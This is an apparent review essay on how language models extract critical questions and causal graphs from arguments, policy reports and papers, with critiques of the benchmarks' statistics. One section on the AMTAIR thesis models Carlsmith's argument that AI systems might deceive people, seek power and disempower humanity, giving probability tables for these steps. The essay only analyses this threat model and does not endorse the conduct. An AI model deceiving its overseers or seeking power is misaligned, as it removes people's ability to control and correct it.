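Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, tested whether models can ask questions that challenge an argument. They collected 220 short passages from sources including 2016 US election debates, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and online comments about airline policy. They produced 4,976 questions about the passages, partly from Walton's templates and partly with the model Llama 3 70B. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it could not. Agreement between two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.54 on the last 250 questions they both labelled while refining the guidelines. About 61 percent of all the questions were labelled useful.

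Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 56.7 percent of its questions rated useful on average across three automatic scoring methods. OpenAI's o4-mini followed with 54.1 percent and GPT-4o with 53.7 percent. Each scoring method tried to match a model's question to a human-labelled one that asked for the same information, then gave it the same label. Questions with no match counted as not useful, so the scores are probably slightly too low.

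Models did much worse at recognising useful questions on their own. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave three models the guidelines but no labelled questions to compare with, the models' labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of at most 0.1. Other prompts, worked examples and further training barely helped.

One mistake concerned an unstated causal claim. In a debate, Hillary Clinton mentioned Bill Clinton's policies together with the economic growth of the 1990s. The annotators thought she was implying that the policies had caused the growth, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning both. They therefore found it useful to ask whether this was true. A small model trained to evaluate other models' output rated the question unhelpful, partly because the passage did not state the causal relationship. An analyst would want a model to infer such relationships. Larger and newer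 models may be better at this, but the study does not cover them.

A model can score well without finding any unstated assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly asked what evidence supported one of the passage's claims, and it outscored the other models because it was better at choosing the claims. An author should be able to answer such questions, but they don't address what the text leaves out. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that models ask many questions about evidence, consequences and definitions, while Walton's templates lead to other kinds. Neither the models nor the templates covered all the valid questions.

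The labelling rules also discourage questions about omitted factors. A question is invalid if it introduces concepts that are not in the passage, and the prompt warned models not to do this. Taken literally, the rule excludes "could employers cut hours?" for an argument that never mentions hours. The vaguer "could something else prevent the effect?" may also be invalid, because it could apply to any text. The rule sensibly keeps models from changing the subject, but it makes the benchmark a poor test of whether a model can find the missing links in a causal graph.

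### Writing good questions and choosing them

Thirteen teams competed on the same 34 passages in 2025. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 67.6 percent of the questions from the winning team, Favero and colleagues, were useful (69 of 102), compared with 52.9 percent for the better of two baseline models. The ranking changed when people marked the questions that had no match in the labelled set. On automatic scoring alone, the winner had 50.0 percent and another team had 61.8 percent.

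The winning method used GPT-4o first to write eight questions, four of them based on the argument schemes in the passage, and then to choose the best three. The dataset came with the schemes labelled, so anyone applying the method to a new policy memo would first have to identify its argument schemes.

Combining prompts with and without schemes seems to have helped. In Favero and colleagues' trials with small open models, 62.4 percent of the questions from the combined prompts were useful, compared with 57.7 percent without schemes and 56.5 percent with schemes only. Another team found that schemes made its questions rigid and formulaic.

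The models were better at writing useful questions than at choosing them. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight questions for each passage and Gemma 2 9B chose three. Of the chosen questions, 59.3 percent were useful, compared with 55.9 percent for a random choice and 93.5 percent for a perfect one. Llama therefore usually wrote at least three useful questions, but Gemma was barely better than chance at picking them out. These figures come from an easier set of passages and from automatic scoring, but the gap between Gemma's choices and perfect ones is large. An analyst with time to read eight questions might do better to see them all than to let a model of this size choose.

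The benchmark has a public leaderboard, but no published scores seem to cover models released after spring 2025. Later work has used the method. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), for example, describes a writing tutor that generates a pool of questions and selects one to discuss with the student.

### Filling in the steps between cause and effect

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to supply the mechanisms that causal claims leave out. The models received 276 cause-effect pairs from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X, and had to list every causal chain that could connect each cause to its effect.

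One pair came from a post saying that extra carbon dioxide had increased plant growth worldwide. Some of the resulting chains ran through photosynthesis or rainfall. In another, carbon dioxide warms the planet, permafrost melts, more nutrients become available and plants grow faster. Someone who doubts that carbon dioxide causes warming could have written the same post but would reject that chain. The prompt contained only the cause and the effect, not the post, so the models could list possible mechanisms but could not determine which one the writer had in mind.

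The number of chains depended heavily on the model. For the pairs from X, Mistral Nemo averaged 4.1 chains per pair, o1 averaged 9.3 and Llama 3.1 Nemotron averaged 20.5. A long list of chains therefore does not mean that a claim rests on many assumptions.

To check whether the models' answers were consistent with their chains, Allein and colleagues split the chains into single links and asked the models about each one. The models classified most of their own links as causal, but they also classified about half of the reversed links as causal. Some reversed links are true, because climate systems contain feedback. For example, melting ice makes the surface less reflective, so it absorbs more heat and more ice melts.

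Allein and colleagues asked models both "does A cause B?" and "is B caused by A?" These questions mean the same thing, so feedback cannot explain why the answers differed. On two measures of disagreement, where 0 means identical answers, the results ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones. In the ReCITE benchmark, by contrast, models that had a paper to read rarely drew a causal arrow backwards. The text probably helps them with direction, but they don't have that help when a step is unstated.

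Allein and colleagues also had people judge 36 of o1's chains, including some that the models had classified as sound and some as broken. The judges were ten master's and doctoral students from a communication faculty, four of whom judged each chain. By majority vote, 27 chains had only causal links and 24 were logically coherent. Allein and colleagues take this as confirmation of the chains' quality, but the students' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.084 for the links and 0.035 for coherence.

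One chain went from rich countries to industrialisation, fossil fuels and a stronger greenhouse effect, then back to rich countries, and then to overconsumption and climate change. It implies that the greenhouse effect makes countries rich, yet two of the four students who judged it found it coherent, so votes like these are weak evidence for or against a chain.

### Checking the steps against climate reports

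*Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026) extended the work from chains to whole graphs and replaced the student judges with a database. It compared three ways of building a graph: a model draws the whole graph at once, a model lists chains and software merges them, or a search adds one event at a time and tries several continuations.

For the database, two annotators extracted 653 cause-effect pairs from 170 statements in IPCC reports. Software then combined pairs that share a link, so if A causes B in one statement and B causes C in another, the database also records that A causes C. This added 907 pairs, for a total of 1,560.

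The added pairs are less certain than the original ones, because the first event in a causal chain does not always cause the last. Allein and colleagues give the example of a chain in which cold narrows blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, high blood pressure leads to stroke, and stroke leads to death. Each link can be true even though cold weather rarely kills anyone in this way, since the rise in blood pressure is usually too small to cause a stroke.

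To check a link in a generated graph, the software looks for events with similarly spelled names in the database. It counts the link as right if the database has a path between them in the same direction, and wrong if the path runs in the opposite direction. It sets aside all other links as unverifiable. The table shows results from several settings.

| How the graphs were built | Source of the pairs | Links generated | Links checked | Right |
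|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, one model | Reddit | 981 | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Merged chains, one model | Reddit | 2,900 | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Event by event, one model, 20 rounds of search | Reddit | 3,734 | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| Event by event, one model, 20 rounds of search | X | 7,459 | 88 | 73 (83%) |
| Merged chains, nine models | X | 76,812 | 545 | 519 (95%) |

The perfect score in the top row is based on only 5 links, out of 981, that the software checked. A method that got only 55 percent of links right would have about a 5 percent chance of getting all five right (0.55⁵). The 519 correct links in the bottom row cannot be luck, but the software checked fewer than 1 percent of the links there too. It could check only links worded similarly to the IPCC reports, so these were probably among the best-known links in climate science.

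More data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the test counts a link as wrong only if it is reversed. In the setting with 981 links, the database contained both events for about 49 of them, but for 44 of these it had no path in either direction. Some of the 44 may be true links that the reports don't mention, and others may be nonsense, but the accuracy figure excludes them all. A model could therefore invent a link between two unrelated events without lowering its accuracy score.

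Matching by spelling adds further errors. It misses paraphrases, as Allein and Moens note, and it can confuse opposites. By their formula, "increase in rainfall" and "decrease in rainfall" are 90 percent similar, above the 75 percent threshold for a match. A link with the wrong sign could therefore count as correct, even though in a policy graph it would show a benefit as a harm.

The database contained a path with intermediate steps between cause and effect for only 4 of the 276 original pairs. Allein and Moens considered that too few to analyse, so they did not use the database to check whether models find the right steps, which was the purpose of the task.

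## Comparisons with human coders on policy documents and research papers

Social scientists were drawing causal graphs from policy documents by hand decades before language models existed, and their results provide a human standard for judging the models. In *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his associates turned policymakers' statements into "cognitive maps", which are graphs of the causal claims a person makes. They wanted to know whether policymakers act on their stated beliefs, and whether a map could be used to predict what someone would do next.

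### Axelrod's coding rules

As Gallhofer explains in a 1979 review of the book, a coder first breaks the text into simple assertions, each with a cause, a linking phrase and an effect. The cause is usually a policy option, and the effect is an immediate aim or an end state the speaker wants. The coder marks each link as positive, negative or neutral, merges assertions that share a cause and an effect, and joins the results into one graph. Gallhofer complains that the book doesn't fully explain the merging. This matters when a speaker first says that sanctions will help and later says that they will backfire.

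Political scientists still use the method. In *Comparative Cognitive Mapping Guidelines* (2015), van Esch and Joosen apply it to Geert Wilders, the leader of a Eurosceptic Dutch party. One path in his map runs:

the EU → (+) loss of sovereignty → (+) Dutch payments to the EU → (+) taxes → (+) recession

Their coders also record what the speaker calls good or in the general interest, and they group synonyms under one label. When a speaker explicitly says that one thing does not affect another, the coders draw an arrow between them and mark it zero. This preserves denials of causation, which most newer collections of causal sentences leave out. But no rule sets how broad a label should be, so two coders who follow the guidelines can still produce different nodes.

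### What trained coders agree on

Van Esch and Joosen report that coders need relatively little training to reach good agreement. They also call the procedure complicated and want coders to have extensive knowledge of the topic and the speaker, which seems to conflict with the first remark. Gallhofer's review describes the agreement among Axelrod's coders as satisfactory but gives no figure.

Gallhofer measured agreement on a related task in *Coders' reliability in the study of decision making concepts* (1978). Three coders, each trained for two weeks, worked with Gallhofer on Dutch cabinet documents from 1900 to 1920. They divided sentences into parts and labelled each part as an action, an outcome, a value, a probability and so on. They worked in two groups, and each group resolved its internal disagreements before Gallhofer compared the two. On a measure similar to kappa, the groups scored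 0.84 on the first set of documents, 0.92 when they repeated the work two months later and 0.86 on a second set. These scores are high, but they cover only passages that both groups had divided in the same way, and the task did not require coders to identify causal links.

Agreement was much lower when people had to identify causes. Coutts, an analyst in the Australian defence department's research arm, had drawn a causal graph of why Australia sends troops abroad, based on its leaders' public statements. For *Group Assessment of Interview Ready Model Reliability* (Coutts, 2015), other analysts received 22 passages with the effect already filled in and chose the cause from a codebook of 36 variables. In Coutts's example of the coding, "They are going at the request of the United Nations" became a link from the United Nations to the deployment in East Timor. The nine analysts whose answers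 counted had a mean kappa of 0.44 with Coutts's coding, and a median of 0.37. The two with experience of this kind of coding both scored above 0.6, so practice may help a good deal.

The same analysts also rated 22 of Coutts's finished codings from 1 to 5, and 88 percent of their ratings were a 4 or a 5. People apparently accept many links that they would not have drawn themselves. A model will therefore score much better if researchers ask people to approve its links than if they check whether it drew the same links as a person.

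### GPT-4 and a programme evaluation

The most direct comparison of a language model with expert coders comes from Causal Map (2025), a company with a stake in the result because it sells software for extracting causal claims from interviews. It tested the software with GPT-4 on interviews from a 2019 evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. Expert analysts had already coded the interviews by hand. The test used 163 statements from three sources, about 15 pages in all. GPT-4 had to list every causal claim with the exact words that supported it, and skip wishes and hypotheticals.

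In one version of the test, GPT-4 made up its own labels for causes and effects. It returned 180 links, and the raters judged 84 percent of them fully correct, meaning that the text made a causal claim, the claim was not hypothetical, and the link had the right endpoints and direction. In the other version, GPT-4 also received a codebook of 29 broad labels from the human coding, and 87 percent of its 172 links were fully correct. Both versions produced about 150 fully correct links, so the codebook mainly reduced the number of flawed ones.

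These figures measure precision by approval, the more lenient of the two approaches in Coutts's workshop. The evidence on recall is weaker because the company compared only the number of links GPT-4 and the experts found. The totals were similar, but two lists of the same length can contain different links. The company did not match the links one by one because, it says, a text has no single correct level of detail and therefore no true list to match against.

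GPT-4's labels did differ from the experts' labels. According to Causal Map's *Can AI accurately map causal claims* (2026), GPT-4 tended to write "received training" where the experts wrote "increased knowledge". The company considers both reasonable, and they may be for a summary of what farmers said. In a causal graph, however, training is a cause of knowledge, so the choice of label moves the node one step along the chain. Neither graph would show the link from training to knowledge, so someone who doubts that the training taught anyone anything could not point to the link they dispute.

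The two maps looked similar after the company grouped the detailed labels under broader ones and kept only the most frequent nodes and links. This is a sensible way to summarise interviews in which many people report the same experience, but it would work badly on a policy memo, where the decisive link may appear only once.

Causal Map also records less information than Axelrod's coders did. It gives the example of someone who says "I was eating less and felt quite lethargic" and later reports eating adequately and feeling more lively. Coders in Axelrod's tradition would probably turn both statements into one link, from the amount eaten to energy. The company's method records only that one thing influenced another and leaves the sign implicit in labels such as "unemployment". Anyone who wanted to multiply signs along a path or reverse one in a stress test would first have to work them out.

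Causal Map announced in December 2025 that the *International Journal of Social Research Methodology* had published a peer-reviewed version of the study, written by two members of the company, Steve Powell and Gabriele Caldas Cabral. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and relatively easy and that the rating was informal, and it advises checking individual links when much depends on them. It also describes GPT-4 as outdated, so a current model might well do better on the same interviews.

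### Claim graphs from 44,852 economics papers

Garg and Fetzer worked on a scale at which nobody could check every link. Their papers come from two series of economics working papers, one American and one European, and date from 1980 to 2023. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, in three stages:

1. The model reads the first 30 pages of a paper and writes a structured summary of its questions, methods and claims, with supporting quotations.
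2. The model reads the summary and lists the paper's links. For each link, it records the cause, the effect, the kind of relationship and the method that the paper's authors used to support it.
3. Other software converts each cause and effect into one of the standard subject codes that economists use to classify research, by finding the code whose description is closest in meaning.

The second stage works from the summary instead of the paper, which may be why the four links for Dube's minimum-wage paper follow its abstract so closely. The graph also can't include any assumption or qualification that the summary omits, such as one that first appears on page 31 of the paper.

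The third stage makes papers comparable but loses some of their meaning. In Garg and Fetzer's graph of a well-known study of social mobility, "parent income" and "income inequality" have the same code. In another of their examples, "imported intermediates", the foreign components that manufacturers buy, received code Y20, which economists use for introductory material such as prefaces. Such broad codes can show which topics economists connect, but someone critiquing a single argument needs the original variables.

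A link counts as causal in this dataset only if the paper supports it with a randomised trial or one of a few recognised methods for estimating causal effects without a trial. Links that rest on theory, correlation or a simulated economy stay in the graph under other labels. By this standard, 23.8 percent of links are causal, and the average share per paper rose from 7.7 percent in 1990 to 31.7 percent in 2020. Similar labels in a policy graph would show an analyst which links rest on a trial and which on reasoning alone. However, the labels record only the method used, so they don't show whether the result of a well-run trial in Tennessee would hold in California.

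### Why nine runs can agree and be wrong

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so Garg and Fetzer ran the first stage three times for each paper and the second stage three times on each summary. This gave nine lists of links per paper, and they kept the links that appeared in at least four. Because each summary produced only three lists, every link they kept came from at least two summaries, which guards against an error in any one of them.

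The answers varied a lot between runs. About 42,400 papers had at least one link that appeared in four or more runs, but only 8,792 had one that appeared in all nine. After filtering, half of the papers appear to keep no more than two non-causal links, and most keep no causal ones. Causal links made up an average of 15 percent of a paper's graph at the filter's loosest setting and 27 percent at its strictest, so claims backed by a recognised method seem to reappear more reliably.

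The filter removes errors that the model makes only occasionally. If the nine runs were independent, an error that the model makes in one run out of ten would have a 61 percent chance of appearing in at least one list, but less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in four or more. An error that it makes in nine runs out of ten would almost certainly pass the filter. The filter would also have a 73 percent chance of removing a genuine link that the model notices in only three runs out of ten.

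Agreement between runs therefore measures how consistent the model's output is. All nine runs use the same model, instructions and pages, so they share the same sources of error, including the biases in judging economic effects that other experiments have measured. If GPT-4o-mini strongly associates minimum wages with employment, it could add that link in all nine runs, even for a paper that doesn't discuss employment. Filtering by agreement might make the problem worse in a policy memo, since a model is likely to repeat conventional links and may extract an author's unusual claim in only a few runs.

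### Checks against hand-coded data

In one of several checks on their links, Garg and Fetzer had the model draw links from only the quotations in each summary, then compared these with the links from the full summaries. With the loosest filter, precision and recall were both 0.78. With the strictest, precision rose to 0.94 and recall fell to 0.42. But the same model had chosen the quotations, so any claim it missed in the paper would be missing from both sets of links. They therefore describe this as a test of self-consistency.

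Two other checks used information from people. Researchers had already recorded by hand the methods used in each of 285 papers. The table shows how well the model's labels matched theirs.

| Method | How it estimates an effect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Compares changes over time in places with and without the policy | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cut-off | 0.73 | 0.75 |
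| Instrumental variables | Uses an outside influence that shifts the cause but affects the outcome in no other way | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The model was nearly always right when it said a paper used instrumental variables, but it missed almost half of the papers that did. Some links that should have been labeled causal therefore presumably were not.

The table leaves out randomised trials, where the results of single runs look much worse. The published rates imply that a typical run labelled about 64 of some 290 papers as using a trial, while the hand-coded data listed two. Garg and Fetzer attribute poor results on rare labels to their rarity. A few false positives can sharply lower precision when a label is rare, but rarity doesn't explain why there were some 60 of them. Either the model applied the label far too freely, or the label means different things in the two sources.

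The remaining check covered 491 papers for which an expert-made list names a cause, an effect and the source of variation the study used. Software scored how similar the model's wording was to the list's, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The average was 0.17 for causes and 0.14 for effects, compared with less than 0.01 when Garg and Fetzer paired papers at random. The model was clearly describing the right papers, but it's impossible to tell from scores this low whether it found the right links, because a good paraphrase and a wrong variable from the same paper could both produce them.

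Garg and Fetzer acknowledge that a full claim graph contains more than any of these benchmarks can test. Nobody has compared their graphs link by link with graphs that people drew from the same papers, the kind of comparison ReCITE makes. Their method is better suited to measuring trends across thousands of papers, where many errors cancel out or stay constant from year to year, than to deciding what one author claimed.

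### From 48 to 85 percent on policy reports

Two research institutes that tested language models on policy reports in 2026 got results that seem to conflict. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, found that baseline systems were right only 48 to 54 percent of the time. *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) reported about 85 percent agreement between the Stockholm Environment Institute's system and human coders.

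The tasks were very different. RAND's systems had to sort claims about a report into six categories of truthfulness, which were meant to separate unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions rather than just true from false. For example, if a report says a higher minimum wage "may reduce hours in small firms" and the claim is that the report found job losses, most readers would see that something is wrong, but they might disagree about whether the claim is partly inaccurate or unsupported. If the six categories were equally common, guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time, so the systems did much better than chance on a hard test.

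The Stockholm system had to find and summarise what an evaluation says about set topics, such as a policy's objectives, its theory of change and its results. Its summary can agree with a human coder's on all of these and still say that a policy "does" have an effect when the evaluation says it "may". Building a causal graph requires finding the passages about causes and then judging whether the text states each causal link, implies it or only says something similar. RAND's lower figure is the better guide to the second step, and a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another's graph.

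Dzebo and Kappe's later work looks more closely at causal claims. It uses small classifiers, much simpler than a chatbot, to sort their full database of 81,758 summaries from 2,164 evaluations and audits on nine variables. One of these is attribution, or how strongly an evaluation credits a result to the policy. On 102 test summaries, the attribution classifier chose the right one of four categories 80.4 percent of the time, the third-lowest score of the nine. Extra training on the language of evaluations improved six of the classifiers but made this one worse. Dzebo and Kappe say this is because recognising a strong causal claim depends on context and definitions. They report an average accuracy of 90 percent across all nine variables, but the figures in their table average 85 percent.

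When the Stockholm team removed headers and footers and extracted tables separately, the average number of summaries per document rose from 21 to 35. The language model had apparently been missing much of the material because of the files' layout. An analyst who uploads a policy report as a PDF could lose causal links in the same way, before the model has interpreted anything.

The choice of model can matter as much as the task. In *Assessing the Validity and Utility of LLM-Supported Qualitative Analysis* (Ghasri, Liddle and colleagues, 2026), three chatbots and two researchers answered the same 41 questions about each of five regional plans for England's National Health Service. Each chatbot was scored on the share of its answers that at least partly agreed with the researchers' or improved on them, for example by finding evidence they had missed. xAI's Grok scored 83.4 percent, ChatGPT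 54.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude 37.1 percent. This range is wider than the gap between RAND and Stockholm, even though all three chatbots had the same task. Each took 5 to 7 minutes per plan, while the researchers took about six hours, and Ghasri and colleagues found no fabrications in the evidence that only a chatbot had reported. Grok did best where the plans gave explicit operational detail, which fits the pattern in ReCITE.

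### Maps drawn from a whole literature

An analyst might find what a policy argument has left out by building a causal map from everything published on the subject. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson (2025), in *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps*, tried this at the University of Oxford with journal papers on policies to decarbonise electricity. They used natural language processing (NLP) to extract factors and links, then compared the resulting map with one from a related participatory exercise.

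The factors were familiar and the individual links made sense, but the map as a whole was misleading because its structure reflected what researchers write about most. If fifty papers estimate the effect of a carbon price on emissions and two discuss delays in connecting wind farms to the grid, the carbon price will dominate the map even if the delays are the main reason emissions stay high. Van Esch and Joosen also count how often a link occurs, but only within one politician's statements, where repetition is a fair sign of what that person wants to stress. Repetition across a literature may show only which questions have good data.

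The map also had too many arrows running straight from a policy to its outcome, and too few of the longer chains that Fu and Barbrook-Johnson consider more realistic. Abstracts often make the same jump, reporting that a policy reduced emissions and leaving the mechanism for later pages. A map with this bias is least useful for stress-testing, because support factors and side effects come in at the intermediate steps. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson stress that the choice of documents and sections shapes the result. They advise settling on a clear purpose first, and expect purely exploratory maps to be flawed.

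They intend such maps as a starting point for work with experts and stakeholders, who can add the missing steps. Coutts planned to use the graph of Australian military decisions in the same way, to save time in interviews with senior officials. A draft gives people something to correct, which Coutts saw as easier than starting from a blank page. But people shown an unreliable draft may adjust its arrows and never mention the factor it left out. Coutts therefore had other analysts test the coding before any official saw the graph.

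## Case reports of complete systems, from text to working model

A complete system has to do every task that the benchmarks test separately, and then produce a model that can compute how a policy would change an outcome. The few people who have built such systems mostly describe one or two worked cases, which can show whether the software runs from start to finish and where it breaks, but not how often it is right.

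### From an argument to a Bayesian network

*AMTAIR* (Meyer, 2025), short for Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling, describes a thesis project that turns arguments about the risks of advanced AI into models. Researchers on an earlier project, Modeling Transformative AI Risk, built such models by hand. AMTAIR takes minutes to model a long argument, which Meyer estimates might take an expert days.

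The software cleans up the document, has a language model (GPT-4 or Claude) extract the argument, converts the model's answer into a table, builds the network and displays it as an interactive diagram. The model first lists the claims and which ones influence which, then adds probabilities in a second step, so a person can correct the structure before any numbers depend on it.

The prompt for the first step tells the model to bring out the author's own causal model and not to improve on it. Even so, a condition can drop out. One of Meyer's illustrations is a short passage about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It predicts that AGI will rapidly improve itself and could then seek power, which would endanger humanity unless people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. The extracted chain is:

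AGI development → intelligence explosion → power-seeking → existential risk

The chain has no node for alignment, although a safety policy might well aim to change that condition.

In the second step, the software lists a question for each probability the network needs. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, one for each combination of causes. The prompt Meyer prints for this step contains these questions and the extracted structure, but not the original document, and instructs the model to estimate the answers. Unless the document is still in the conversation, the model can use the author's numbers only if it learned them in training. Where a probability is missing, Meyer assumes maximum uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no event means 50 percent if nothing else is known. Meyer calls this conservative, but 50 percent would be an alarmingly high estimate for a catastrophe.

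The result is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The last two nodes of Meyer's main case make a small example:

human disempowerment → existential catastrophe

The network puts the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity at 20.8 percent. If that happens, there is a 95 percent chance that it destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is what "existential catastrophe" means here. If it doesn't happen, the chance is zero. The overall chance is therefore:

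P(catastrophe) = 0.208 × 0.95 + 0.792 × 0 = 0.198

An analyst estimates a policy's effect by changing an entry and recomputing. A policy that halved the chance of disempowerment would also halve the chance of catastrophe, from about 20 to about 10 percent.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

These numbers come from AMTAIR's version of a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He argues that AI systems able to plan and act strategically might seek power in ways nobody intended, and that this could end in catastrophe. AMTAIR turned the report into 23 nodes and 29 links. One chain of links runs from the incentives to build such systems to decisions to deploy them, then to power-seeking by the systems, disempowerment and catastrophe.

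The network needed answers to more than 100 probability questions. Carlsmith's report gives estimates for six main steps, so most of the answers had to come from the language model. The node for deployment, for example, has this table:

| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 90% |
| Strong | No | 75% |
| Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Weak | No | 30% |

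The values are plausible, but AMTAIR's format has no place to record whether a number came from Carlsmith or the model, so a reader who disputes the 60 percent cannot tell where that figure came from.

The printed network is also inconsistent, because it gives the overall chance of catastrophe as 5 percent while its tables imply about 20 percent. For 5 percent to be right, the chance of disempowerment would have to be about 5.3 percent, not the 20.8 percent in the network. That figure probably comes from the wrong step in Carlsmith's argument. He put his first three steps at 65, 80 and 40 percent, which multiply to exactly 20.8 percent, but disempowerment is the fifth step. Checking that each pair of probabilities adds up to 100 percent would not reveal the mistake, because 5 and 95 do.

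Meyer's practice example, a three-sentence story about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, contains a similar error. According to the tables, the sprinkler is on 32.2 percent of the time, but Meyer's output lists that figure for wet grass and 44.8 percent for the sprinkler, apparently swapping the two values. Recomputing each overall probability from the tables would catch this error and the earlier one.

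To show how the network could inform policy, Meyer imagines requiring companies to obtain a safety certificate before deploying an AI system. Under this rule, the chance that they deploy a misaligned system falls from 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, and the risk of catastrophe from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. Meyer presents this as a sketch of how an evaluation might go.

The answer mostly reflects the assumption about how well certification works. If risk rises in proportion to deployment, the same cut would bring 5 percent down to between 0.7 and 1.4 percent without using a network. The assumption comes from Meyer's guess about similar rules in other fields. The deployment table also depends on incentives and deception, so it contains no entry for deployment given misalignment. An analyst would have to decide how certification changes each of the four rows, and a rule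 that works only when the AI is not deceiving anyone would be much less effective than Meyer's example suggests.

### What Meyer tested and what Meyer proposed

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who are both experienced in formal logic, made graphs by hand for comparison. The table separates the checks that took place from those Meyer only outlines.

| Check | Status | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
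| Rain and sprinkler story | Done | Correct links; two probabilities apparently swapped |
| Carlsmith's report, compared with graphs made by hand | Done | "High agreement" on the main links, without figures |
| A paper on near-term AI by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, two graphs made by hand | Done | Near-perfect agreement on structure; probabilities up to 30 points apart |
| AMTAIR's graph of the same paper, scored against those two | Not reported | None |
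| Comparison with graphs by 5 to 10 experts | Proposed | None |
| Texts designed to mislead the system | Proposed | None |

Meyer thinks the system would become useful at 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy, but this figure is likewise not a measurement.

The reported agreement between the two people is hard to believe. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, prints both of their graphs. Each has the same 15 nodes with almost identical descriptions, and the clearest difference is that one has "cooperation" where the other has "corporation". Two people working separately would be unlikely to word all 15 descriptions so similarly. The appendix also mentions that one of them named a node "Corporate_Power", but neither graph contains that name. Perhaps Meyer printed two copies of one graph by mistake. Either way, these graphs can't be used to judge how far independent readers would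 agree.

Meyer reports that the two people needed four to six hours each and that AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes. But the appendix describes only what AMTAIR would probably do with the paper, such as find the main risks and miss some of the implicit mechanisms.

Carlsmith's report is the only full-length argument with a published AMTAIR network. It is unusually easy to extract, because Carlsmith sets out his steps and gives a probability for each, and the language model had probably seen discussions of it in training. Even a flawless graph would be little evidence of how often the system succeeds, since a system that got only half of all arguments right would have an even chance of getting the first one right.

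### The objection of false precision

In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer considers the objection that exact probabilities for unprecedented events lend false confidence to speculation. Meyer replies that the system can use ranges instead of single values, and that every result is conditional, so 5 percent is the risk only given Carlsmith's assumptions. A rough value is often enough, because the decision may depend only on whether a probability is closer to 10 or 90 percent. Experts who call something "highly likely" are already reasoning with probabilities, and writing them down lets others criticize those probabilities.

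The last point is a good one, since nobody could have noticed the mismatch between 5 and 20 percent if the argument had stayed in prose. But it only justifies numbers that an author would accept as a fair rendering of their view, and many of the numbers in the Carlsmith network came from the language model. They are also single values, some given to three decimal places, despite the promise of ranges.

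Ranges would make the results look much less exact. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that AI "may intensify cyber warfare". Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could take this to mean anything from 40 to 70 percent. If an argument needed three such steps in a row, the chance of all three would be 6 percent on the low reading and 34 percent on the high one. An analyst could stress-test the argument by varying these readings, and might find that the author's choice of "may" over "will probably" affects the result more than any link in the graph.

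### One event with several names

AMTAIR reads one document at a time. Kameyama and colleagues combine many documents, so they have to merge different names for the same event, such as their three phrases about tariffs. Their system looks for events that tend to occur in the same documents, so giving each phrase its own node would weaken the evidence.

Suppose that 60 of 100 documents mention tighter tariffs, and that each of the three phrases appears in 20 of them. A weaker yen appears in 45 of those 60 documents, spread evenly among the phrases, and in 10 of the other 40. These invented numbers give:

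| Node | Weaker yen, when the document mentions the node | Weaker yen, when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All three phrases merged | 75% | 25% |
| One phrase alone | 75% | 50% |

Splitting the event cuts the difference from 50 percentage points to 25, because documents that use the other two phrases now count as not mentioning it.

To merge phrases, the software converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups those that are close together. A language model then looks at about five typical members of each group and names the group in at most ten words. In the case study on President Trump and Japan, this left some near-duplicates, such as "Stricter export controls on China affecting Japanese businesses" and "U.S. tightens export controls on China, focusing on technology". The list also includes advice to monitor US policy through 2028, which the final graph shows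 as an effect of export controls even though it is not an event in the economy.

The links come from causal discovery, a family of statistical methods that infer a graph from data. The main method here first tests whether each pair of events is related across the documents. It then drops a link if the relation disappears when it accounts for other events, and uses the remaining pattern to set the direction of some links. With 30 events, there are 435 pairs to test. Kameyama and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 10 percent as an example. At that rate, about 43 pairs would pass the first test by chance if no events were related, although later tests would remove some of them.

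Such a graph doesn't record what any document claims about a link, so an analysis that denies a causal link between tariffs and a weaker yen could count as evidence for that link. The graph also omits the order of events within a document. Because a language model wrote all 100 analyses, the graph describes how that model tends to write about the subject, as Kameyama and colleagues acknowledge.

They tried the method on two topics and did not test the graphs against outside data. They find it somewhat encouraging that published reports make similar arguments, but the model may have learned those arguments from reports like them. One chain runs from US technology controls, through rules that favour local production, to Japanese investment in American car plants. An analyst could use this chain to check whether a trade memo has overlooked something, but could not attribute it to the memo's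 author.

### Tools that draw loops and build simulations

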